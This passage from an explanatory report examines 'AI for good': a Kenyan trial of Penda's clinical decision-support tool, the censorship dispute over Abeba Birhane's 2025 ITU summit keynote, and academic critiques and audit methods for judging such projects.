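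The improvement in the notes did hold up. When the Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, they found that with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of people with high blood pressure or malnourished children. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, whereas Korom and colleagues had found that visits took about three minutes longer with the tool.

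Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the officer makes a mistake. Not prescribing a needless antibiotic is better medicine, but the child with diarrhoea would probably have recovered anyway. Part of the benefit goes to other people, because bacteria become resistant more slowly. Other mistakes, such as missing high blood pressure, may do no visible damage for years.

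Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 figures imply, and one such error in 50 causes a treatment failure within two weeks. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but at that rate the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. Detecting the smaller effect would take nearly 300,000 patients by the standard formula, even before allowing for the grouping of patients by officer. The tool could therefore prevent thousands of errors a year with an effect on short-term health too small for this trial to detect. The trial cannot distinguish this possibility from one in which the tool mostly improves paperwork.

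Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably learned from the tool already.

Individual successes are hard to weigh against an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit that occurs once in several thousand visits, or a harm that is just as rare. Officers are also less likely to notice when the tool's advice has misled them than when it has helped. The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, and reviewers attributed none of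 them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Pressure to heed the warnings

At first, officers ignored many of the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit still produced a red warning. The software also ran silently during visits with officers who didn't have the tool, so Penda could calculate the share for them too. In the first month it was 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing the warnings made little difference.

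Some of the reasons were technical, such as slow responses and pop-ups that did not reliably appear. According to OpenAI, officers also did not know how important the red alerts were. Penda fixed the software and had respected colleagues coach officers at each clinic. Managers praised officers who used the tool well, and Penda sent each officer their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

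An officer could still overrule any alert, but doing so now counted against them in a ranking that managers could see, even if the officer was right. In the 2025 ratings, physicians found no treatment error in 32% of the visits where the treatment warning stayed red. One officer complained of getting red alerts for injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. Officers could also improve their rank by rewording a note until the warning went away, much as teachers can inflate the grades that a student-risk model relies on.

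There is also a strong argument for the pressure. Clinicians have the freedom to decide mainly for the patient's benefit, and in the trial, where Penda added no incentives, that freedom often worked against the patient. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 72%.

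Penda could ask officers for a short reason whenever they overrule a red alert, and have a senior clinician review a sample. This could keep most of the benefit with less strain on officers' autonomy, as managers would judge them by their reasoning rather than by the colour of the alert. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in which officers described the tool as an aid that preserved their autonomy. However, the study behind that claim, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, covers February to October 2024, before the compulsory pop-ups and the rankings.

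The effect on skill is also uncertain. During the 2025 study, the share of visits whose first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed at 45 to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning. It may also mean that they had learned to write notes that the software was less likely to flag. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills. A fair test would be to switch the tool off after a year and compare these officers with colleagues who never had it, but neither study did this.

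### Consent and patient data

The 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form, which lets Penda use de-identified data for research, and an ethics committee decided that no further consent was necessary. Patients agreed to the form in 78% of eligible visits, and the researchers excluded the rest from the analysis. But the tool was designed to check every visit, so refusing the form apparently kept a patient's record out of the study but not out of the software. The trial set a higher standard by requiring patients' written consent before the consultation, after they had learned that clinicians would use an AI tool.

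One patient in the 2025 comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the software produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. The officer could not see them because alerts were hidden in that group. A study needs a comparison group, and nobody had yet shown that the alerts helped. Still, Penda had reviewed the red alerts during the first month and found them generally of high quality. It could not have sent every hidden alert to a supervisor, since nearly half of the group's visits began with one, but it could have defined a short list of life-threatening signs for which alerts would be revealed.

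Both research teams say that the model received no patient identifiers. Penda trains officers to leave names out of their notes. When its data team checked the notes for the 2025 study, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 and removed them before the researchers saw the notes. During a visit, however, the record goes to OpenAI within seconds, too quickly for a person to check it first. At 1,000 visits a day, one note with a possible identifier might leave the clinic every two days. The leak is small compared with the stored access keys of the German pandemic app, but the information is medical and goes to a company abroad.

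### Renting a general model

Amsterdam's team knew which 3,400 files its model was trained on and could change their weights. Penda cannot do this because OpenAI does not give customers GPT-4o's training data. Customers can train the model further on their own examples, but Penda chose to guide it with written instructions. Agweyu and colleagues warn in their safety review that many such models are trained mostly on data that do not reflect the diseases and resources of poorer countries. The earlier version of the tool treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", the officers' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

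Penda's main remedy is the text it sends with each request, which explains local diseases, guidelines and clinic routines. This works fairly well, since the reviewers found that 99% of the earlier version's responses followed local guidelines. But instructions can correct only the mistakes that someone has noticed, so a builder who rents a model has to put more effort into testing it and monitoring it in use.

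Renting also makes Penda dependent on one supplier's prices and decisions, even though the model cost only about four US cents per patient in the trial. Korom and colleagues designed the tool so that Penda could switch models. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 507 written Kenyan cases in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. The five included DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, which organisations can run on their own computers. In the study's preprint, the ranges for the models' scores broadly overlapped. That makes switching realistic, but the threshold between yellow and red warnings might differ with a new model, so Penda would have to test the warnings again.

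OpenAI, the supplier, also sets some of the limits on harm. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. The company's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. This version came after both studies, so it did not govern the model they tested.

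Under such an arrangement, OpenAI sets the outer limits, Penda sets the medical standards within them through its instructions, and the officer decides what to do for the patient. A small clinic network gains protections it could not build itself, but it also accepts limits that a foreign company can rewrite without asking Kenyan patients or clinicians. General values such as "harm minimisation" do not settle medical questions, such as whether a child's missing blood pressure reading deserves a red alert. AI Consult flagged these missing readings early on, and Penda had to correct it because its clinics do not routinely take children's blood pressure.

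No Kenyan regulator checks how these limits fit together. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which oversees medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Ethics committees approved both studies, but they don't oversee the everyday use that follows.

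## The United Nations' AI for Good summit and the dispute over the word "good"

Governments, aid agencies and AI companies meet every year at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva to discuss what AI should do for people. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, launched the summit in 2017. The summit promotes AI that serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that include ending poverty and hunger.

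ITU organises the summit with more than 50 UN partners, and Switzerland is co-convener. Companies help pay for it as diamond, gold or silver sponsors. ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* (2023) offered them packages that included an online keynote or webinar, a visible logo and statistics about their audience. According to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), the 2026 summit had a "paid model", with free entry for government delegations, UN agencies, civil society delegations and people under 18.

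### What ITU presents as results

The 2026 summit and the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development held in the same week, together drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). For the summit itself, ITU lists a new group on standards for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, three new partners for a training scheme, and a series of competitions and awards. The training scheme offers more than 200 courses in 13 languages, according to ITU's secretary-general, Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*.

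The standards may matter most in the long run. In March 2025 ITU adopted what its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the 2026 summit launched an initiative, led by a state-backed Chinese academy, to build a testing system around the standard. Whoever writes a benchmark helps decide what counts as safe, so the academy, as well as American companies, has a chance to define "good".

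Almost everything on ITU's list was launched, taught or rewarded by ITU or its partners, and the list includes no measured change in anyone's health, income or safety. The organisers can hardly measure such changes within the week of a summit, but after nine years they could follow up earlier prizewinners and report how many people still use their systems.

### The keynote of July 2025

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, agreed to give a keynote at the 2025 summit. Her topic was "technosolutionism", the belief that social problems have technological solutions. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she submitted her abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. On the morning of 8 July, two hours before the talk, organisers told her that the talk needed substantial changes. She could either turn it into an informal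 conversation without slides, or go through the slides with them and take things out.

The table combines her blog post with the interview she gave Goudarzi two days after the talk, in *AI for good, with caveats* (2025).

| In the original slides | What the organisers wanted, by her account | What she presented |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel | Remove them | No mentions |
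| The word "genocide" | Replace it with "war crimes" | "War crimes" |
| A slide connecting Meta with illegal downloading of data | Remove it | No slide |
| "No AI for War Crimes", with the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco | Remove it, or add hundreds of other logos | The slide as she made it |

Birhane refused to give up the last slide. The organisers told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later, shortly before she went on stage. She suspects they relented because another speaker had suggested she talk to The New York Times. The online video is missing the first five or six minutes, and she says nobody has explained why.

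ITU told Coda Story, a news site that published a condensed version of Birhane's post, that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. According to Coda Story, ITU did not deny demanding cuts. ITU's statement of general policy therefore hardly conflicts with Birhane's account of what happened that morning. She published both versions of her slides, so anyone can compare them.

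ITU has not given its reasons. It answers to 194 member states, and "genocide" is a grave legal charge against one of them, which could explain the changes about Gaza. The objection to the logos looks more like concern for companies, some of which are ITU members or sponsor the summit. Birhane's account does not show that any company asked for the cuts, and organisers may try to protect a sponsor without being told to. The timing is harder to defend, because the organisers had had the slides for a week.

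Much of the criticism remained in the slides Birhane presented, *AI for Social Good* (2025). They cover AI products that fell short of their makers' claims, the energy that AI consumes and the lack of accountability. They include the June 2025 investigation of Amsterdam's welfare algorithm, and Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) names welfare algorithms as her main example. On one slide, she writes that companies which enable war crimes are not reliable stewards of social good. The organisers apparently tolerated such general criticism but objected when she named a state or a company. But explicability requires that someone answer for what a system does, and an accusation against "the industry" doesn't oblige anyone in particular to respond.

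Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the summit's main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The other 37 belonged to none of these groups. Industry had more than four times as many speakers as universities and civil society combined, which are the groups most likely to criticise it.

### What changed in 2026

When Coda Story published its version, Birhane said that nobody from ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised. ITU's closing statement for 2026 does not mention the dispute or any new rule on how organisers vet talks. Computer Says Maybe's *Abeba Birhane* reports that MozFest, a technology festival, invited her to give the full talk. On 15 July 2026, five days after the summit closed, she spoke alongside Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity at Access Now's counter-event, *Not AI for Good*.

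The 2026 summit had its own dispute over who gets to speak. The new commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs it with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. ITU's *About the Commission* says the commission brings together leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions. But Stokel-Walker found no members from civil society or universities.

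More than 45 organisations and experts protested in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They welcome the summit and ITU's leadership, and base their argument on ITU's two decades of helping to maintain the principle that governments and companies should not run the internet without civil society, universities and technical experts. The signatories object that civil society is too often invited "to observe rather than participate", or to comment once others have set the priorities. They ask for seats on the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work. ITU says new commissioners will join and widen the range of perspectives, so it could still address the objection.

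### Green: "good" without a politics

Ben Green's 2019 paper *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* criticises computer scientists for assuming that everybody knows what is good, and that a tool that reduces crime or poverty must therefore be good. People who agree that crime is bad can disagree about whether more police patrols are the answer, so a researcher who builds software to plan patrols has taken a side. Green adds that computer scientists rarely ask what kind of social change their tools bring about. He compares their approach to a "greedy algorithm", a procedure that always takes the step that looks best at the moment.

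Suppose a welfare office can afford one of two projects. A better fraud detector would cut needless investigations by 10% this year. Simpler rules would change nothing this year but would halve needless investigations in three years, because fewer people would make mistakes. An office that always picks the largest immediate gain buys the detector, and next year it faces the same choice and buys an upgrade. It may never simplify the rules, even though every purchase was an improvement. The detector may also make reform less likely, because the office would then have staff, contracts and habits that depend on suspicion.

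An example in Bogdan-Martin's speech can be used to reply. She imagines a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot in Kiswahili about her swollen legs. It might tell her not to worry, whereas in English it would probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. A correct answer could save her life this month, and it would be cruel to make her wait for health system reform.

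This is a good argument against inaction, which Green does not recommend. He wants researchers to ask whether a small improvement leads towards the larger change or away from it. A better answer in Kiswahili does not hinder a campaign for more midwives, so there is no reason to wait. But a fraud detector strengthens the practice that reformers want to replace, so they have a reason to object even if it works. Birhane makes a similar distinction when she tells Goudarzi that AI should "aid people" and not catch them out. She gives the example of software that helps former prisoners return to society, instead of software that predicts who will reoffend.

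### Who gains from the label?

Buyers can stop buying a product that disappoints them. Berendt points out that the people AI for good is meant to help generally do not pay for it, so no market price shows what it is worth to them. The label "good" is used in place of a price to indicate the system's value, but the people who apply it usually fund or build the system and have reasons to judge it generously.

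A company gains reputation, and Birhane accuses companies of using social good as a shield while they sell technology for war. In *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, an open letter written the week before one of the summits, scholars and human rights advocates ask the UN to stop lending such companies legitimacy. A company may also gain data. Birhane objects that generative AI companies train on people's data without their consent, and a charitable project could open up records that a company would struggle to buy, such as speech in a rare language or the notes of a rural clinic.

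One can reply that motives matter less than results. Patients do not pay the full price of a vaccine programme either, and nobody thinks worse of it. Corporate funding does not always produce flattering results, since OpenAI paid for the first large study of Penda's assistant, which found no clear benefit to patients. ITU also has a practical excuse for courting companies. Its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said at the 2026 summit that binding global rules are practically impossible in the current political climate. Since ITU cannot compel companies, it has to persuade them, and it can only do that if they take part.

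All this may justify inviting companies, but not letting them decide what is good. Voters can remove a government that runs a bad vaccine programme, and courts can order it to pay compensation. The people a summit project is meant to help have no such power over the summit. ITU also has a reason to keep accusations off the stage, because it depends on the companies' goodwill. Independent members on the commission would reduce that problem without driving the companies away.

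### Madianou: aid, data and colonial relations

Mirca Madianou's 2021 article *Nonhuman Humanitarianism* examines chatbots that aid agencies use to communicate with refugees and disaster victims. Madianou interviewed several groups involved in the work and concluded that the chatbots reduce communication to bare exchanges of information, which increases the distance between agencies and recipients. Agencies present the chatbots as doing nearly the opposite, as an efficient way to listen to people and be accountable to them.

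She argues more broadly that this reproduces colonial relations, even if nobody intends it to. The designers' largely European values shape what the chatbot can talk about. People in crisis supply data and serve as test subjects for unproven technology, which moves value from poorer places to richer ones. They cannot realistically refuse, because the same agencies provide their food and shelter. In her view, calling the result "AI for good" hides this inequality.

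An aid worker might answer that when an agency has ten staff for 50,000 refugees, most people would get no reply at all without the chatbot. Madianou's finding that the chatbots were not intelligent is also dated, since language models now handle far more complicated questions. But her main argument stands, because better software does not change who owns the data or who can switch the system off.

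A more promising answer is that people in poorer countries increasingly build their own systems. Bogdan-Martin's Kiswahili example leads to Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos. Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* describes Mama Mate, a maternal health system from Tanzania that won an award at the summit for providing care offline, on solar power and in several languages. Local ownership removes part of the problem, but a local builder may still rent a foreign model, as Penda does, or choose a project to suit an international jury.

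### Papers that name no place

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, May 2026) surveys how research papers on "agentic" AI for social good describe the places and people the work is meant to help. Agentic systems plan, coordinate or act towards a goal over time. Searches based on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals produced 177 candidate papers, and 112 from 2015 to 2026 remained after screening. Two language models labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and one of the researchers labelled 50 by hand.

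Of the 112 papers, 82 (73%) did not say where the system was meant to operate. Nemkova and colleagues then sorted the papers by the kind of goal each served. The table covers the 110 they could sort.

| Goals | Papers | Mention any geography, even "global" | Name a country, city, region or population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and society (such as justice, education, equality) | 47 | 6 (13%) | 0 |
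| Health and welfare | 38 | 14 (37%) | 6 (16%) |
| Environment and infrastructure | 25 | 10 (40%) | 3 (12%) |

Researchers thus say the least about location in the applications where it probably matters most. A fever is much the same in Lagos and Lima, but a system that advises a court depends on local law. Nemkova and colleagues call this omission "moral abstraction". They also found that only 28 papers (25%) reported even a small real-world test, and only five reported a field deployment.

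The first column of percentages is more reliable than the second, which rests on very few papers. The named places in the table add up to nine, but the study's text gives 14, and the two papers missing from the table cannot account for the difference. The zero also depends on a rule that put each paper with several goals in the group of its lowest-numbered goal. Under this rule, one paper on peace and justice that names a place went into another group. Abstracts are also short, so a paper may describe its setting in detail later.

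The study records where systems are meant to be used but not where their builders live, so it cannot show whether rich countries are designing for poor ones, as Madianou's argument would suggest. It does show that many researchers claim a benefit without publicly saying who should receive it, and they cannot consult a community if they have not identified it.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

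Ethics washing uses ethical language or procedure to make a project look acceptable without changing it, so the way to detect it is to ask what the ethics changed. By that standard, Amsterdam's consultations and bias tests were not ethics washing, because the consultations altered the model's variables and the tests helped to end the project. The summit's treatment of Birhane looks worse, because inviting a critic and then editing her slides could have let the organisers take credit for open debate while restricting it.

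In her 2020 paper *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti warns that critics angry at companies for misusing the word "ethics" begin to treat ethics itself as a fraud. She traces this to three misunderstandings: critics take ethics for a public relations strategy, see it as a rival to political action, or dismiss moral philosophy as an academic luxury. In her view, ethics is a form of inquiry that people need to judge between policies, including those the critics prefer.

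Birhane's own case supports this. If "good" were merely a sales word, she could say only that she dislikes the summit, not that it fails to be good. On her last slide, she asks for space for internal criticism and for a measure of impact based on what happens in society, which are ethical demands. Critics can fairly reply to Bietti that most of them attack institutions, not moral philosophy. But Bietti's argument doesn't defend ITU either, because an inquiry is worth little if participants aren't allowed to state the facts.

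### Berendt's four questions

Berendt offers a way to carry out such an inquiry on a single project. She illustrates her four questions with drug abuse:

1. **What is the problem?** It may be that people use drugs, that users commit crimes or that users die. Each version calls for a different response. Engineers also need a well-defined task, and they may forget how much they left out in order to get one.
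2. **Who defines it?** Police, doctors and users would choose different versions, and users in prison have little chance to be heard.
3. **What is the role of knowledge?** Most users already know that drugs are dangerous, so telling them again may achieve nothing.
4. **What are the important side effects and dynamics?** A policing program, for example, can end up learning from arrests that its own advice produced.

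A hopeful example for the third question comes from researchers who used data to show that people with an addiction are especially likely to die of an overdose soon after leaving prison. They then handed out emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell significantly. The data analysis helped save lives only because someone also supplied the kits.

Berendt read 99 contributions to four conferences, 56 of them from the 2018 AI for Good summit, to see whether researchers were asking such questions. The vast majority had one social goal and one computational goal and did not discuss alternatives. In most, the partner organisation defined the problem and usually supplied the data as well. One contribution described a process in which several groups formulated the problem, and one considered how the system and its surroundings might change each other. Berendt coded everything alone, and because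 many of the summit's contributions were only slides, some teams may have done more than they reported.

She proposes to build the questions into development through "ethics pen-testing". In computer security, a penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points before a criminal does. In the ethical version, people other than the developer, including members of the groups a project affects, should look for weaknesses in the claim that it serves the common good. The test is meant to improve the system, and no system passes completely.

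### Attacking a prizewinner

Adegoke's work is a fair subject for criticism because Bogdan-Martin presented it as an example to follow. According to her, he built a speech recognition system that runs offline on cheap devices and adapted it to Kiswahili. His language model for health questionnaires won a competition that ITU ran with Zindi, an African platform for data science contests.

A tester would first ask whether the model solves the problem in the story. The pregnant woman wanted an answer, but a questionnaire normally collects answers from patients. Even if the model answered her, it could not diagnose pre-eclampsia, which requires a blood pressure reading and usually a urine test. If the nearest clinic is a day away, removing the language barrier would solve only part of her problem.

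The tester would next ask who decided what a good answer is. Swollen legs are common in healthy pregnancies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women ask about them and 50 have pre-eclampsia. A model that sends everyone to a clinic misses no cases but causes 950 needless journeys. Another sends 45 of the 50 and 95 of the others, which spares 855 women the journey but wrongly reassures five. The second model may score higher in a competition, but mothers and midwives should have a say in whether that trade-off is acceptable. Bogdan-Martin does not mention whether any of them helped to set the task. Kiswahili is mainly an East African language and Adegoke works in Nigeria, so the tester would also want to know which native speakers checked the answers.

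On the role of knowledge, the overdose kits suggest that a warning would be more useful if it included the address of a clinic with a blood pressure monitor, and more useful still if it also went to a health worker. As for side effects, a woman who trusts the system may put off seeing a midwife, and the system may send a small clinic more women than the clinic can handle. Running the system offline protects her privacy because her questions can stay on the device, but a correction to a dangerous answer may then reach her late or never.

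These points show how much a keynote speaker can leave out when calling a project good. The project isn't necessarily bad, and several of the problems would be easy to fix.

Berendt acknowledges that the method's main difficulty is that testers and developers may disagree about whether anything is broken. Security testers and their clients agree that a stolen password means the system has failed, but an ethical tester may attack a project in the name of a goal that its developer does not share. Developers have told her that they would feel attacked in their good intentions, or that the testers would simply nag. A pen-test is also better at raising questions than establishing facts. It can reveal that nobody knows how often the model reassures women who are ill, but finding out takes an audit of its answers.

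## Auditing what "AI for good" projects achieve

Theresa Züger, Laura State and Lena Winter of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin published a method in January 2026 for outsiders to audit AI projects that claim to serve society or the environment. The method is for projects that are already running, so auditors can examine what a system has done, which an assessment before use can only predict.

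Züger and colleagues spent about eight months developing the Impact-AI method with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that already audits companies for their effect on the public interest. They first tried the method on a project at their own institute.

### Five criteria and a longer view

Half of the standard comes from earlier research on the public interest, which gives five criteria for an AI project:

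1. Public justification: the team explains openly why the project serves a public interest, why it uses AI and why AI does better than the alternatives.
2. Equity: the system promotes equality in its purpose and its design, which is more than avoiding discrimination.
3. Deliberation and participatory design: affected people can influence the design and the running of the project in a meaningful way.
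4. Technical safeguards: the data are good, the system is accurate, and privacy and security are protected.
5. Openness for validation: third parties can check whether the system does what its makers intended.

A project can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Amsterdam, for example, was unusually open about Smart Check but overruled the Participation Council on whether to build it.

The other half of the standard is sustainability, which a UN commission defined in 1987 as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. It takes into account people who cannot join the deliberation. After a fair debate, a town could agree on a system that suits all its residents but runs in a data centre that drains another region's water. Züger and colleagues give the two ideas equal weight and expect them to conflict sometimes. Within sustainability, they rank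 the environment first, then society, then the economy, because the last two depend on a habitable planet.

### From the first conversation to the fourth interview

The auditors begin by talking to the project's owners and reading what is publicly available. They request details of funding, earlier audits and the technical documentation, and independent experts brief them on the field. They then tailor the interview guide, dropping questions that don't fit and adding others. For example, a chatbot team has to say which language model it builds on, and a fraud-detection team has to explain its threshold.

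The four main interviews cover 68 topics and 218 questions.

| Interview | Who answers | What the auditors want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Project governance | Organisational lead | Who makes decisions, what the project should change and how, and whether the team considered options without AI |
| Project sustainability | Organisational lead | Who can use the system, how people can complain, what affected people changed in the design, possible harms, working conditions and funding |
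| AI system facts | Technical lead | How the model works, what makes its performance vary, where the data came from and whether people consented |
| AI system sustainability | Technical lead | Discrimination, privacy, security, energy use, hardware, and whether others can reuse the model and data |

The first interview covers the project's theory of change, a step-by-step account of how its work is supposed to lead to the intended result. This account shows which steps the team has evidence for and which it only hopes will happen.

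Most of the questions are open, so interviewees can raise issues the auditors had not thought of. A few are less neutral. In one, the auditor asks whether AI systems "inherently built on practices of extraction and exploitative working conditions" could ever serve the public interest. A project lead who hears this learns the auditor's opinion before answering.

### Rating the answers

Afterwards the auditors sort the transcripts and documents by topic and rate the project on 32 criteria. Each criterion is a question, and the rating is one of five colours from green to red. The table applies one question from each of the six groups of criteria to an invented charity, which collects unsold food from supermarkets and uses a program to forecast which shops will have the most left over. In the last column, 5 stands for green and 1 for red.

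| Group (number of criteria) | One of the questions | What the auditors find | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (7) | Is there convincing evidence that the project achieved what it set out to do? | The charity reports 60 tonnes of food a year but compares this with nothing | 2 |
| Transparency and participation (4) | Did the people concerned have a proper part in design and use? | Drivers helped to plan the routes, but people who receive the food had no say | 3 |
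| Model and data (4) | Does the model perform well enough for the project's purpose? | Forecasts are good for large shops and poor for small ones | 4 |
| Social sustainability (10) | Has the team thought about possible harm and acted to prevent it? | It noticed that remote districts were losing deliveries and reserved a van for them | 5 |
| Environmental sustainability (4) | Has the team properly considered energy use and emissions? | It knows how much electricity its own computers use, but not its cloud supplier's | 3 |
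| Economic sustainability (3) | Is the team working to keep the project going? | The grant ends in a year and there is no plan | 1 |

The average of these ratings is 3, which would not show the charity's missing funds or its good work in remote districts. Züger and colleagues describe a matrix rather than an overall score. It arranges the criteria by stage of the system's life, from planning through data and model to use, so that a reader without technical training can see where the problems are.

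Only one of the 32 criteria directly concerns evidence that the project achieved its aims. Most of the others concern how the team works, how good the model is and what side effects the team has considered. A project could be rated green on almost every criterion without anyone knowing whether it helps. This is less odd on the procedural view of the public interest, which treats fair participation as part of what makes a project good. But the environment gets only four criteria, none of them weighted, although Züger and colleagues say it should come first.

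The catalogue has already changed. The project's website, HIIG's *Impact AI*, now describes seven steps and 25 criteria. In the interview *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger tells Döbereiner that the criteria draw on the principles the UN adopted for its own use of AI. One of these is necessity, which means checking whether there is a much simpler way to solve the problem.

### The first published audit: Full Fact AI

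HIIG started with projects meant to support democracy. It had found little evidence for or against the claim that AI supports democracy, according to its *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026). HIIG's first published report covers Full Fact AI, software from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, and sets out strengths, possible improvements and recommendations.

The software monitors news, politicians' statements and online videos for claims that may be worth checking. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers*, the organisation has begun using generative AI to search video transcripts for health claims, specific advice and emotive language. The program ranks the passages it finds, and a fact checker watches the relevant part of the video before deciding what to do. The program doesn't judge whether a claim is true, so a ranking mistake cannot by itself label a true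 claim false. But it can cause fact checkers to miss a false claim, because they may not have time to look at passages ranked near the bottom.

Full Fact's theory of change requires the software to find a false claim, a fact checker to refute it, the correction to reach people who heard the claim, and either some of those people to change their minds or the speaker to withdraw the claim. The evidence on Full Fact's website mostly concerns the early steps. Under the heading of impact, Full Fact describes how the tool found the section of a two-hour podcast that contained serious vaccine misinformation. Full Fact (2025) adds that organisations in 40 countries have used the tools, in English, French and Arabic.

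The podcast shows that the software can save time, and its use in 40 countries shows that other organisations find it worth paying for a licence. Neither shows that fewer people believe falsehoods about vaccines. To assess that, an auditor would want to know how many claims fact checkers would have missed without the tool and what happened after they published corrections. The tool's performance in each language also matters, since a tool that works better in English than in Arabic would leave Arabic speakers with more unchecked claims.

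### Goals as labels

A much quicker way to describe what a project does for society is to match it to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *A definition, benchmark and database of AI for social good initiatives* (Cowls, Tsamados and colleagues, 2021) does this for a database of 108 projects. The goals gave the researchers a common vocabulary for projects as different as crop monitoring and disease detection, and let them show which goals attracted many projects and which attracted few. They also required some documented sign of a positive impact, but a newspaper article could be enough.

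A count like this shows reasonably well where people are working, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of progress. A match records only the field a project works in. The invented food charity would match the goals on hunger, responsible consumption and climate even if its vans collected no food.

Lists of AI projects can match them only loosely to the Sustainable Development Goals. IRCAI (2025), an AI research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices, lists an AI assessment method from GIZ, Germany's development agency, under six goals, including zero hunger, gender equality and life on land. GIZ tested the method on seven AI activities in six countries, and the six goals may reflect the purposes of those activities. But the method does not directly reduce hunger, and the goals listed are not evidence of whether it improved any of the seven activities.

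The UN measures progress on the goals, but its indicators mostly describe whole countries. The share of a population that is undernourished depends on harvests, wages and wars, so a fall in that share doesn't show whether one charity's software helped. Counting the goals a project advances also ignores any harm it does. A project that advances three goals and sets back a fourth would score higher than one that advances two and harms nobody.

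HIIG's auditors also use the goals for orientation. One of their original 32 criteria is whether a project's stated aim has an understandable connection to sustainability, which is still a form of matching. But they then ask for evidence of results and check whether the same project causes harm.

### Who evaluates the models underneath

A charity that rents a language model cannot tell an auditor how much energy it took to train the model, or what the people who labelled the training data earned, unless the developer discloses this. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how often anyone reports such information about foundation models. It did not cover the applications built on them.

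Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, including research papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders. The researchers scored each report on seven topics. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with too little detail about the method, and 3 if a reader could understand the evaluation. They also interviewed ten people at companies and other organisations that develop models.

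Developers' evaluations scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' scored 2.64. The gap is real, but these averages probably exaggerate it. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside work topic by topic, so a paper usually entered the sample because it had evaluated something. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports had evaluated anything, and scored whatever was left out as zero. The 0.77 average must also cover more than the release reports, because those average 0.56 when calculated from the paper's quarterly figures.

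The same quarterly figures give an average for each topic in the release reports.

| Topic | Average score in developers' release reports (0 to 3) | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Test the model directly |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.72 | Test the model directly |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Test the model directly |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Estimate, unless the developer discloses computing and energy use |
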